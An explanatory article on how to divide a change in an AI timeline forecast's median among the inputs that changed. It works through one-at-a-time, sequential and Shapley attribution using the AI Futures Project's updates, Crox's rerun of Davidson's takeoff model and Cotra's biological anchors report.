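# Attributing a change in an AI timeline forecast's median to its individual inputs

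## Forecast medians, their inputs and the problem of dividing a change

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do all of a leading AI company's programming. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates and quote the median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level. Many of these forecasts come from quantitative models with a few inputs, which can be numbers, distributions or data series. The inputs might include how fast companies add computing power, how fast algorithms improve, and how capable an AI has to be to meet the stated level.

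Forecasters usually revise several inputs at once as evidence comes in, and the median moves. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and gave several reasons. The group, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts again that November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Attribution means dividing the movement of the median among the inputs that changed, so that readers can see how much each contributed. In most models, the answer depends on the rule chosen for dividing it.

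### What a timeline model does

A timeline model combines a requirement for the milestone with a projection of the quantity in which the requirement is measured, and the forecast date is when that quantity reaches the requirement. For example, in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a model with three inputs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. Its measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time of writing, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling of "uplift minus 1" every five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

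Changing an input changes the date. Kokotajlo's uplift figure of 2 was a compromise between a study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic, whose answers averaged 4. Using 4 instead of 2 in the same calculation gives a date of about September 2027, eight months earlier.

Larger forecasting models often state the requirement in effective compute, meaning training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes with a short history of the approach. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" based the requirement on estimates of the computation needed to train a human brain, and reached a median of 2050.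 Tom Davidson later added feedback, in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up the growth that leads to the next AI. The AI Futures Project kept the feedback but set the requirement by extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Feedback matters for attribution because it makes the inputs' effects depend on one another. A faster start makes every later improvement arrive sooner, which alters how much changing any other input shifts the median.

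### Medians, simulations and central runs

The inputs are uncertain, so forecasters give each one a probability distribution and use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for every input, run the model, record the resulting date, and repeat this many times. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a way of carrying uncertainty from a model's inputs to its output, which the modeller then summarises with a mean, a median or a variance. The median of a timeline model's simulated dates is the forecast median.

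Timeline forecasters have a good reason to prefer the median to the mean. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, put his 10th percentile for the Automated Coder at June 2027, his median at January 2030 and his 90th percentile at October 2070. That long tail of late dates would make the mean years later than the median, and the mean does not exist if the milestone never arrives in some of the simulations. The median avoids both problems, but it is only one point on the curve, so new evidence could halve the length of Lifland's tail without changing his median.

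An alternative that takes less compute is the central run, a single run with every input at its median or best-guess value. The AI Futures Project switched to central runs when it explained how its 2025 model differed from the previous one, because a person can follow a single trajectory from start to finish. The date from a central run need not equal the median of the simulations, so dividing the change in one among the inputs does not necessarily give the right division for the other.

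A forecaster's final median can differ from the model's because the forecaster adjusts the output by judgement. In December 2025, the simulations with Lifland's inputs had a median of late 2030, but his all-things-considered forecast, which includes such adjustments, had a median of mid 2032. He added the time mostly to account for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. If a forecaster changes an adjustment like this between two forecasts, rerunning the model cannot show how much the change contributed to the shift in the median. The discussion below covers the part of the shift that reruns can measure.

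### A small model and a notation

Take a model simple enough to work by hand:

years to arrival = G / (c + a)

Here G is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute still needed, c is the yearly growth of physical compute, and a is the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in orders of magnitude. The values are invented. Suppose a forecaster revises all three inputs at once:

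| Input | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| G, orders of magnitude still needed | 12 | 9 |
| c, yearly growth of physical compute | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a, yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Years to arrival | 24 | 9 |

The forecast has shortened by 15 years. How many of the 15 belong to G, how many to c, and how many to a?

M(S) is the date the model gives when the inputs in the set S have their new values and the rest have their old ones. M(none) is the old forecast, M(all) is the new one, and the total change is M(all) − M(none), here 9 − 24 = −15 years. The other runs are hybrids, such as M(G), which combines the new requirement with the old growth rates. With three inputs there are eight runs, including the old and new forecasts. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, set up the general problem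 in the same way. They shift some inputs to the new case, hold the others at the base case, and compare the result with the base case, which gives the difference M(S) − M(none).

Whether M is a calendar date or a number of years doesn't matter if both forecasts use the same starting day. If they don't, the starting day is one more input that changed.

Hybrid runs describe forecasts that nobody made. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021), which divides an investment fund's results among the features of its strategy, lists this as one of two main difficulties, because one can observe what the fund earned but must simulate what it would have earned with a feature switched off. This is less of a problem for timeline forecasts, because the median is itself the output of a model, and anyone with the model and both sets of inputs can compute the hybrids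 exactly. The other difficulty is conceptual and remains even with the code.

### Why sums divide and quotients do not

In the small model, the change in the total growth rate, c + a, can be divided cleanly between its two inputs. The rate rises from 0.5 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year. Physical compute adds 0.2 and algorithms add 0.3, regardless of which the forecaster updates first. When a formula only adds its inputs, a change in one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

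For the years to arrival, by contrast, each input's share of the change depends on the order in which the inputs are updated. If the growth rate is treated as a single input, only it and the requirement G change. Updating G first lowers the forecast from 24 years to 9 / 0.5 = 18, which attributes 6 years of the drop to G and leaves 9 for growth. Updating growth first lowers the forecast from 24 years to 12 / 1.0 = 12, which attributes 12 years to growth and leaves 3 for G, half its share under the first order.

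Both figures for G are correct. Removing three orders of magnitude shortens the forecast by six years if progress is half an order of magnitude a year, and by three years if it is one order of magnitude a year.

The algebra shows where the missing years go. Call u the number of years it takes to cover one order of magnitude, which is 1 / (c + a) and falls from 2 to 1. Then years to arrival = G × u, and the change has three terms:

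ΔG × u + G × Δu + ΔG × Δu = (−3 × 2) + (12 × −1) + (−3 × −1) = −6 − 12 + 3 = −15

The first term is the effect of changing G alone, and the second is that of changing growth alone. The last term, +3 years, is the interaction, which is the effect of changing both minus the sum of the separate effects. For any two inputs i and j it equals M(i, j) − M(i) − M(j) + M(none), here 9 − 18 − 12 + 24 = 3. With more inputs there can be further terms for each group of three, four and so on. Fontana, Tavoni and Vantini (2020), in *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses*, apply this expansion to models of climate and the economy. They also give a shortcut for finding how much interaction involves a given input, which is to subtract its first-in effect (the movement when it changes before all the others) from its last-in effect (the movement when it changes after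 them). For G that is −3 − (−6) = 3.

Interaction between inputs can be large enough to reverse their ranking. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) illustrates this with a sales forecast. A model predicts a price of $2 and a volume of 16, so sales of $32, while the actual figures are $1, 10 and $10. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $12 to volume and $10 to price, so an analyst could defend naming either component as the worse one. Mei and Lin are explaining a forecast's error, but they note that the same methods apply to the gap between two versions of a model, which is what a timeline forecaster needs to explain.

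Logarithms turn products into sums, so the two-input problem has a single answer in ratios. The forecast fell to 3/8 of its old length because G fell to 3/4 of its old value and u fell to 1/2. But people ask about timelines in years, and converting the ratios back into years requires a further convention (Mei and Lin describe one). This method also fails for the three-input version, because the logarithm of c + a does not separate into a part for c and a part for a.

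Moehle and colleagues state that the order of substitution makes no difference if and only if the result is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each feature that is switched on. Few timeline models will meet this condition, because dividing a distance by a speed already violates it and the serious models also include feedback.

### What a split should satisfy

Since the model does not settle the matter, one can ask what a reasonable split would look like and see which rules deliver it.

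The inputs' contributions should add up to the total change. If the forecast moved by 15 years and the contributions sum to 18, something has been counted twice. Moehle and colleagues give an extreme case with two features, either of which can raise performance from 0 to 1 on its own. Switching each one on alone suggests that they contributed 1 apiece, or 2 in total, while switching each one off with the other left on suggests that neither contributed anything.

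An input that did not change should get none of the 15 years. A rule that divided them according to each input's general importance would break this requirement.

The attribution also shouldn't depend on what the inputs are called or the order in which they are listed, because neither affects the forecaster's beliefs. Borgonovo and colleagues formally state all three conditions as properties of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

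### Attribution and sensitivity analysis

Attribution concerns one change that somebody actually made to a forecast's inputs, from a known old setting to a known new one. Sensitivity analysis, a large set of methods for relating a model's outputs to its inputs, instead concerns how the output would respond to changes that might happen. Saltelli and colleagues define it as the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output can be apportioned to the different sources of uncertainty in its inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, separate local methods, which examine a model around one particular setting of its inputs, from global ones, which cover the whole range and generally need a probability distribution over it.

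A forecast may be extremely sensitive to an input, but if that input did not change, its share of the revision is zero. In the small model, a and c have identical sensitivities because they enter only through their sum, but a changed by 0.3 and c by 0.2.

Multiplying each sensitivity by the change in its input also fails to divide the change in the median correctly. At the old values, each additional order of magnitude in G adds 2 years to the forecast, and each additional unit of yearly growth subtracts 48. Multiplying by the actual changes gives reductions of 6 years for G, 9.6 for c and 14.4 for a. These total 30 years, which is more than the original forecast of 24 and would put the AI's arrival six years in the past. The method fails because sensitivities are accurate only for small changes, and revisions to timeline models are often larger.

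Attribution shares some vocabulary with sensitivity analysis, which causes confusion. Francom and Nachtsheim also cover Shapley values, but theirs divide the variance of an output, whereas a timeline forecaster wants to divide a number of years. Varying one factor at a time is also a common form of sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues criticise it harshly because, with ten inputs, it leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. That figure isn't relevant to attribution, where only combinations of old and new values matter. Their underlying objection still applies, because changing one input at a time never shows what happens when two change together.

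### Three methods

One-at-a-time substitution changes one input to its new value while the others stay old, records how far the median moves, and resets the input before going on to the next. *Profit and loss attribution* (2023), a study of the breakdowns that European rules require of some insurers, gives "bump and reset" as another name for this method. Sequential substitution changes the inputs one after another without resetting and credits each with the movement at its step. Insurers call this a waterfall, and banks call it a walk. The Shapley method averages each input's effect over every possible order of substitution. For n inputs, Moehle and colleagues count n + 1 model runs for one-at-a-time or sequential substitution and 2ⁿ for Shapley. With ten inputs, that is 11 runs compared with 1,024.

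## One change at a time: the 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model

In 2025, John Crox updated two inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and published the dates it gave for each of the four combinations of old and new values. The model simulates how AI gradually automates economic tasks, including the research that improves AI. Its default settings gave a date of about 2040 for full economic automation, when AI can do every task that people were doing in 2020 at a competitive price.

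Crox raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x a year to about 12x, using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. He also lowered the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train an AI that can automate everything, from Davidson's 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². To get the new figure, he judged that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked upwards from their effective compute.

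### The four runs

| Growth of effective compute | Training requirement | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2040 |
| New | Old | late 2034 |
| Old | New | 2032 |
| New | New | late 2028 |

If "late" means 0.8 of the way through a year, the forecast moved by 2040 − 2028.8 = 11.2 years.

One-at-a-time substitution compares each of the two hybrid runs with the old forecast. The new growth figures alone bring the date forward by 5.2 years, and the new requirement alone brings it forward by 8 years. These first-in effects sum to 13.2 years, 2 years more than the forecast moved.

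The same runs also give the last-in effects. If the requirement has already changed, the new growth figures move the date from 2032 to 2028.8, which is 3.2 years earlier. If growth has already changed, the new requirement moves the date from 2034.8 to 2028.8, which is 6 years earlier. These effects sum to 9.2 years, two years less than the total change.

| Years earlier | First-in | Last-in | Average of the two orders |
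|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Requirement | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Sum | 13.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 |

Only the average adds up to the actual change. (With two inputs, it is the Shapley value.)

The dates are loosely worded. If "late" can mean any time in the last third of a year, and a year given alone can mean any point within it, the interaction could be anywhere from eight months to three years and four months. On every reading, the requirement has a larger effect than growth in both columns.

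### Why the effects overlap

Crox's new requirement reduces the growth in effective compute that AI still needs by about 3.7 orders of magnitude. The time this saves depends on how fast effective compute grows. At a constant 2.5x a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, that growth would have taken a little over nine years. At a constant 12x a year, it would have taken less than three and a half. As in the small model above, each change therefore saves less time if the other has already been made.

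Davidson's model gave 8 and 6 years rather than 9.3 and 3.4, so the overlap is smaller than this arithmetic predicts. One likely reason is that growth does not stay at 12x. The model caps the share of computing power used to train AI at 10%, and under Davidson's original settings training compute reaches that limit in about 2029 and then grows by only 25% a year. Training compute therefore probably covers much of the distance between 2 × 10³² and 10³⁶ after its fastest years of growth. Feedback also matters, because a lower requirement lets AI of a given size do more of the research, which raises the growth rate as well as shortening the distance. Only further runs of the model could separate these causes.

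### Does growth explain "about half"?

Crox concluded that the growth figures were responsible for about half of the change in timelines. If growth changes first, as in the order he presented his updates, it accounts for 5.2 of the 11.2 years, or 46%. If the requirement changes first, growth accounts for 3.2 years, or 29%. The average of the two shares is 38%.

His headline date was about 2030 rather than late 2028, which makes the total change ten years. Growth accounts for 52% of that if it is changed first, but only 20% if it is changed last, because the new requirement alone brings the date to 2032. So "about half" fairly describes growth's effect when it is changed first, under either total, but a reader who concluded that the requirement explained only the other half would underrate the requirement.

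The headline also includes adjustments that the four runs leave out. To build his scenarios, Crox switched from Davidson's model to spreadsheets. He slowed the growth of physical compute from 4x a year to 2.5x by about 2030, because of the cost of data centres, and slowed algorithmic progress at half that rate. He also left out the feedback from AI-assisted research until the last year or so before full automation. His central date was 2027 or 2028, his aggressive date 2026 and his conservative date 2035. Their mean is about 2030, later than the central date because of the conservative scenario. The extra year or so between late 2028 and 2030 therefore comes from using a different model and a different summary, and swapping an input can't undo either change.

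Spending has not slowed in the way Crox assumed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, compared with the 2.5x in his update. Those figures cover everything a company spends on computing, so a modeller could not use them directly as an input for the size of training runs.

### The requirement depends on the growth figures

The table of four runs lists growth and the requirement as separate inputs, but Crox used the new growth figures to work out the new requirement. He first estimated the effective compute behind the AI of 2024, measured relative to the algorithms of 2022. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose size and amount of training data Meta had published, he started with about 3 × 10²⁵ physical operations and assumed that algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, which gave about 5 × 10²⁶. A similar but rougher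 estimate for OpenAI's o1, using its price to guess its size, gave 10²⁷. He took this as the level of current systems and added a little over five orders of magnitude, the distance in Davidson's model from automating 2.5% of tasks to automating all of them.

The threefold yearly gain is one of the new growth figures; Davidson had assumed about 1.3x. Over the two and a half years that Crox's estimate for Llama implies, his lower rate would make the effective compute of current systems eight times smaller. The requirement would shrink by the same factor, to about 2.5 × 10³¹.

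This affects the run with old growth and the new requirement, which gave 2032. In that run algorithms improve at Davidson's slow rate, but the requirement is based on their efficiency having tripled every year. A consistent version would use the smaller requirement. At 2.5x a year, growth takes a little over two years to cover the difference of 0.9 orders of magnitude, so full automation would arrive in about 2030 and the last-in effect of growth would fall from 3.2 years to about one. This estimate is rough because it ignores feedback and assumes constant growth, but the correction is large relative to the original 3.2-year effect.

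The growth figures therefore make the date earlier by speeding up future progress, but they also make it later by raising the estimate of how much effective compute it took to reach today's abilities, which raises the requirement. Crox's runs count this delay as part of the requirement's effect. To separate the two, one could treat the 2.5% estimate as the input and have the model calculate the requirement from it.

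The direction of an effect can depend on what the modeller holds fixed. Davidson's model includes a gap of about six orders of magnitude between AI that can automate 1% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Narrowing this gap delays full automation if the modeller holds the requirement for full automation fixed, because AI then automates less at low levels of compute and gives researchers less help. If the modeller instead holds today's level of automation fixed, a narrower gap lowers the requirement and brings the date forward. Crox held today's level fixed in his aggressive scenario, where he cut the gap to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

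The growth input also combines several changes. Crox raised the growth rate of the share of chips used for training from 1.55x to 2.5x a year, and the growth rate of the labour, capital and computing power used in hardware research from 1% to 14% a year. He set the inputs to software research to grow 2.4x a year, which in Davidson's model makes algorithms about three times as efficient. The four runs change all of these together, so they cannot show how much of the 5.2 years comes from chips and how much from algorithms.

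### Why was Cotra's forecast late?

People who blame a failed forecast on one of its inputs face the same problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used Crox's work to ask why Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors predicted human-level AI so late, with a median he gives as 2053. He argues that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year when it turned out to be 200%.

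Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for an AI that could transform the economy, since researchers could not optimise for it directly as they could for a benchmark. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

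The logarithms of yearly multiples add, so this shortfall can be divided exactly. Raising 1.3x to 1.7x adds 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, and raising 1.7x to 3x adds 0.25. So about 30% of the shortfall came from Cotra's downward adjustment and 70% from a benchmark whose rate was too low for frontier AI.

The same method can divide the error in total growth between algorithms and physical compute. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, while Epoch AI's figures came to 10.7x. Since Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to contribute 1.3x a year, they must have expected physical compute to grow about 2.8x.

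| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured | Difference, orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x | 0.36 |
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 0.11 |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | 0.47 |

Algorithms supply about three quarters of the rise, which supports Alexander's decision to single them out. But that share depends on the starting growth rate. Crox put the old rate in Davidson's model at 2.5x rather than 3.6x, which lowers the share to 58% if the figures for algorithms stay the same.

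The change in growth rate can be divided exactly between algorithms and physical compute, but the number of years attributed to each depends on which is corrected first. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes 21.6 years at 3.6x a year and 11.7 years at 10.7x, so correcting the growth rate shortens the time by 9.9 years. Correcting algorithms first removes 8.5 of those years, or 86%. Correcting them after physical compute removes 6.4 years, or 64%. Algorithmic progress is the larger error in both orders.

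This calculation partly supports Alexander's remark that correcting the algorithmic progress parameter alone would have made the forecast nearly right. Counting from 2020, growth of 10.7x a year would cover the twelve orders of magnitude by about 2032, and with only algorithmic progress corrected, the date would be 2033. However, constant growth of 3.6x a year would have covered them by about 2042, eleven years before Cotra's date. Her model must therefore have had either slower growth in later years or more than twelve orders of magnitude to cover, so correcting the yearly multiples would not remove all of the error.

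Alexander's other evidence is weaker. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers, and takes this to show that growth was the problem. But when Crox changed only the growth figures, the model gave late 2034. Reaching 2030 also took the lower training requirement, which moved the date six years earlier even after growth had changed. Algorithmic progress is only one part of the growth change, so correcting it alone would presumably have given an even later date.

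Alexander considers the requirement but sets it aside. Cotra averaged several estimates of it, and Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible one, based on a human brain that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the result. This is a sensible test of Cotra's weighting, but it cannot detect an error in the estimate he keeps. David Schneider-Joseph raised a possible error of this kind in a comment Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

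Crossing those 2.5 orders of magnitude takes 4.5 years at the growth rate Cotra expected and 2.4 years at the rate Epoch AI measured. Correcting growth first, as Alexander does, therefore makes the requirement matter less than correcting the requirement first would.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, instead blames the estimate of the requirement, which it considers the hard part of the forecast and thinks Cotra got seriously wrong. The reply also attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem. It argues that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter objected that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far it can change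 the longer trend.

Crox found that lowering the requirement moved Davidson's date further than faster growth did, which gives some support to the complaint about the requirement. Test-time compute is harder to assess this way because Cotra's model had no input for it, so there is no old value to replace. A modeller could count it as algorithmic progress, which Alexander's diagnosis already includes, or add it as a new input, but then part of the change in the date would come from the model's structure.

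### Two effects for every input

Crox's four runs give both effects for both inputs. Borgonovo's finite-change sensitivity indices extend this to models with many inputs. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) sets out the procedure and applies it to a nuclear reactor. In the notation used earlier, the indices for an input i are:

first-order index = M(i) − M(none)

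total index = M(all) − M(all except i)

These are the first-in and last-in effects. The total index includes the input's own effect and all its interactions with other inputs.

Calculating every interaction separately would take 2ⁿ runs for n inputs, but the total index needs only one hybrid run per input. The modeller starts from the old forecast and switches each input alone to its new value, then starts from the new forecast and switches each input alone back to its old value. Each pass takes n + 1 runs, or 2n + 2 in total. For the reactor's 45 inputs, that is 92 runs, compared with about 35 trillion for every combination.

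The formula overstates the number of runs needed for very small models. With two inputs, changing everything except growth is the same as changing only the requirement, so four different runs are enough. With three inputs, the procedure uses all eight possible runs. With four or more, it uses fewer runs than testing every combination.

The first-in effect is how far the old forecast would have moved if the forecaster had learned only this one thing. The last-in effect is how far the new forecast would move back if this change turned out to be a mistake. Crox called his growth figures uncontroversial and his new requirement more debatable. A reader who accepts the growth figures but rejects the requirement should therefore use the requirement's last-in effect and expect full automation in late 2034, six years later than in Crox's final run.

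The gap between an input's first-in and last-in effects measures how much its credit depends on the other changes. The input overlaps with the others if its last-in effect is smaller, as it is for both of Crox's inputs, and reinforces them if it is larger. In the reactor model, the output is the yearly frequency of core damage, and the inputs are the frequency of a coolant accident and the probabilities of 44 further failures. One of these is the failure of a backup pump's heating and ventilation. Raising its probability does little while everything else remains reliable, but matters more when other equipment is failing too, so the input ranks 26th by first-in effect and third by last-in effect. Across the 44 failures, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.03, so first-in effects would have been almost useless for predicting which failures matter in combination.

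Overlap can also be far greater than in Crox's update. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* includes a standard test function with eight inputs, whose value falls by 69 when all eight change. The first-in effects sum to a fall of 149 and the last-in effects to a fall of 18. The most influential input accounts for 49 of the 69 if it changes first and 8 if it changes last.

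A small gap between an input's first-in and last-in effects is less informative than a large one. If the input overlaps with one input and reinforces another, the two interactions can cancel, leaving the first-in and last-in effects equal even though the order still matters. For the same reason, when a forecaster changes three or more inputs, an input's effect in a middle position can lie outside the range between its first-in and last-in effects. The gap also does not identify which inputs interact. Francom and Nachtsheim describe the same limit for indices that divide variance, where a total effect larger than the main effect shows that an input interacts with others but not which ones.

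The procedure also works when the output is a curve instead of a single date. Fontana and colleagues calculate the indices at each point in time for such models. Doing the same for a timeline forecast would show how much each input changed the probability of arrival by 2028, 2030 or any other date.

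## Changes made in sequence: the five-year shift in the AI Futures Project's model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that gave a later date. The group attributed the difference to four changes and assigned a number of years to each. These numbers add up to the total shift, unlike the first-in effects of Crox's two updates.

The milestone is the superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as an AI that can do any coding task that the leading AI company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. The old model's date for this milestone was January 2027, and the new model's is December 2031.

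| Change | Years later |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | about 1 |
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 |
| Computing power for experiments becomes an input | about 1 |
| Total | about 5 |

The new parameter estimates mostly concern the growth of time horizons. About 0.6 of that year comes from the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, which had grown more slowly than the old model's median settings predicted. The group noted that this leaves out the good results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate, which point the other way.

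The two-year item corrects the feedback from AI-assisted research, which the old model overstated in two ways. It left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the pace of research would make algorithms improve twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. It also gave too large a speed-up to AIs short of the milestone. An AI halfway to the milestone, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provided half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder would make research 25 times faster, an AI halfway there would already make it five times faster. A bug caused about half of this excess, and the group's choice of interpolation method caused the rest.

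In the last two changes, the group lowered its projections for the leading company's computing power and workforce, and added an input to software progress. The new input is the computing power that researchers use to run experiments, which the group added because the old model had included only labour.

### What the five years measure

The figures are rough. If the group rounded to the nearest year, the weaker feedback accounts for between 1.5 and 2.5 years, or 31% to 51% of the total. It is still the largest item, or tied for largest, but each of the others could be from 0.5 to 1.5 years, so the rounded figures don't show how the others rank.

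The dates come from central runs with Eli Lifland's parameters. The medians of the simulations were also five years apart, but each change might account for a different share of the shift in the simulations. The comparison starts from the April 2025 model, which Lifland revised in May. That revision made his timelines somewhat longer, so the five years include its effect.

The old model also had two variants. The group used the one in which time horizons grow superexponentially, meaning each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before, because the new model's median settings are superexponential too. The exponential variant gives a date of September 2028, which would reduce the shift to 3.25 years.

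The announcement gives no order for the changes and refers readers to supplementary materials for more on them and their effects. The four figures add up to the total, which suggests that they are steps in a sequence. This is weak evidence, because rounding four figures to the nearest year can hide a gap of up to two years, as large as the interaction in Crox's update.

### Why the steps always add up

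In sequential substitution, each input keeps its new value while the modeller changes the next one. For three inputs, the credits are:

M(1) − M(none)

M(1, 2) − M(1)

M(1, 2, 3) − M(1, 2)

When these are added, M(1) and M(1, 2) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave M(1, 2, 3) − M(none), the total change. This holds for any model, however strongly its inputs interact, because each interaction is credited to whichever of the inputs involved changes last.

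It also works for every order, so a sum that matches the total is no evidence that the order was a good one. In the small model from the beginning, the forecast falls by 15 years when the remaining distance G, the growth of physical compute c and the growth of algorithmic efficiency a all change. Two of the possible orders divide the 15 years as follows:

| Order | G | c | a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
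| G, then c, then a | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 15 |
| a, then c, then G | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 15 |

Algorithmic progress gets the smallest share in one order and by far the largest in the other.

Any of the three inputs can change first and either of the remaining two can change second, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. In general, n inputs have n! orders, which is 24 for the four December changes and about 3.6 million for ten inputs. An input's credit has fewer possible values, because it depends on which inputs changed earlier but not on their order. With four inputs, each has at most eight possible credits.

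Changing an input early can raise or lower its credit, depending on the direction of the revision. In the small model, every change shortens the forecast, and each input gets the most credit when it is changed first. When every change lengthens the forecast, as in December, inputs can get more credit when they are changed later.

An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose the old model required six years of research at the unaided human pace, and AI made research three times faster, so the milestone was two years away. The new model requires eight years of research, and AI makes it only 1.5 times faster, so the milestone is 5.3 years away. If the amount of research changes first, it adds 0.7 years and the smaller speedup adds 2.7. If the speedup changes first, it adds 2 years and the extra research adds 1.3, because the extra research takes longer when AI helps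 less.

If the December changes combine in this way, weakening the feedback first would have made the shift from slow progress in time horizons larger than 0.6 years. The group concluded that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. That conclusion probably doesn't depend on the order of the changes, because the weaker feedback and the addition of experiment compute account for about three of the five years, well over twice the 0.6. It is less secure if the lower projections for computing power and staff also count as evidence.

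### Orders that cannot be run

Some of the 24 orders may be impossible. For example, a parameter for how much a shortage of computing power limits experiments has no old value in a model without experiments, so modellers have to add experiments to the model before they can change the parameter.

The lower projection for computing power raises a similar problem, because it can slow down experiments only in a model that includes them. The model can be run with the two changes made in either order. If the group lowered the projection before adding experiments, the delay from slower experiments would be attributed to adding them. If it added experiments first, the same delay would be attributed to the lower projection.

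Each requirement of this kind reduces the number of possible orders. Four changes can be made in 24 orders, but only 12 remain if one change has to come before another, and only six if it has to come before all three others.

Modellers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the new input a neutral value that reproduces the old model. For example, the old model implicitly assumed that improvements never get harder to find, so a modeller could add a parameter for diminishing returns, initially set to none, and then change it at any point in the sequence.

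This becomes difficult when the whole model changes. In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project called its forthcoming model a "significant restructuring" of the old one. If no settings of a new model reproduce the old one, the modeller needs a separate step for the change in structure, which involves running the new model with the old inputs, as far as they translate, and attributing the resulting shift in the median to the restructuring. Inputs that exist in both models can be updated before or after this step, but inputs that exist only in the new model have to be updated after it.

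The group's new headline milestone is the Automated Coder, but for this comparison it used the new model to forecast the same milestone as before, the superhuman coder. Otherwise, the change of milestone would have been a fifth item in the breakdown of the shift.

### The exponential switch

The same announcement shows how much an input's effect can depend on the others. Daniel Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential trend on theoretical grounds. He expects AI eventually to outperform humans at tasks of any length. The time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential trend can never reach.

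To measure the assumption's effect, he switched the trend to exponential and kept his other parameters fixed. This moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. He then also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the pace since companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training in which AI learns from rewards). With both changes, the forecast was 2030.

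These are three of the four possible runs. The missing one combines the superexponential trend with the four-month doubling time. The shorter doubling time cut the exponential forecast from 8.5 years to 4.5, counting from the end of 2025 to the middle of each forecast year. The same proportional cut would reduce the superexponential forecast from 3.5 years to about 1.9, giving a rough estimate of late 2027.

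| Years later | Exponential trend | Four-month doubling time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend changes first (Kokotajlo's runs) | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Doubling time changes first (estimate) | 2.6 | −1.6 | 1 |

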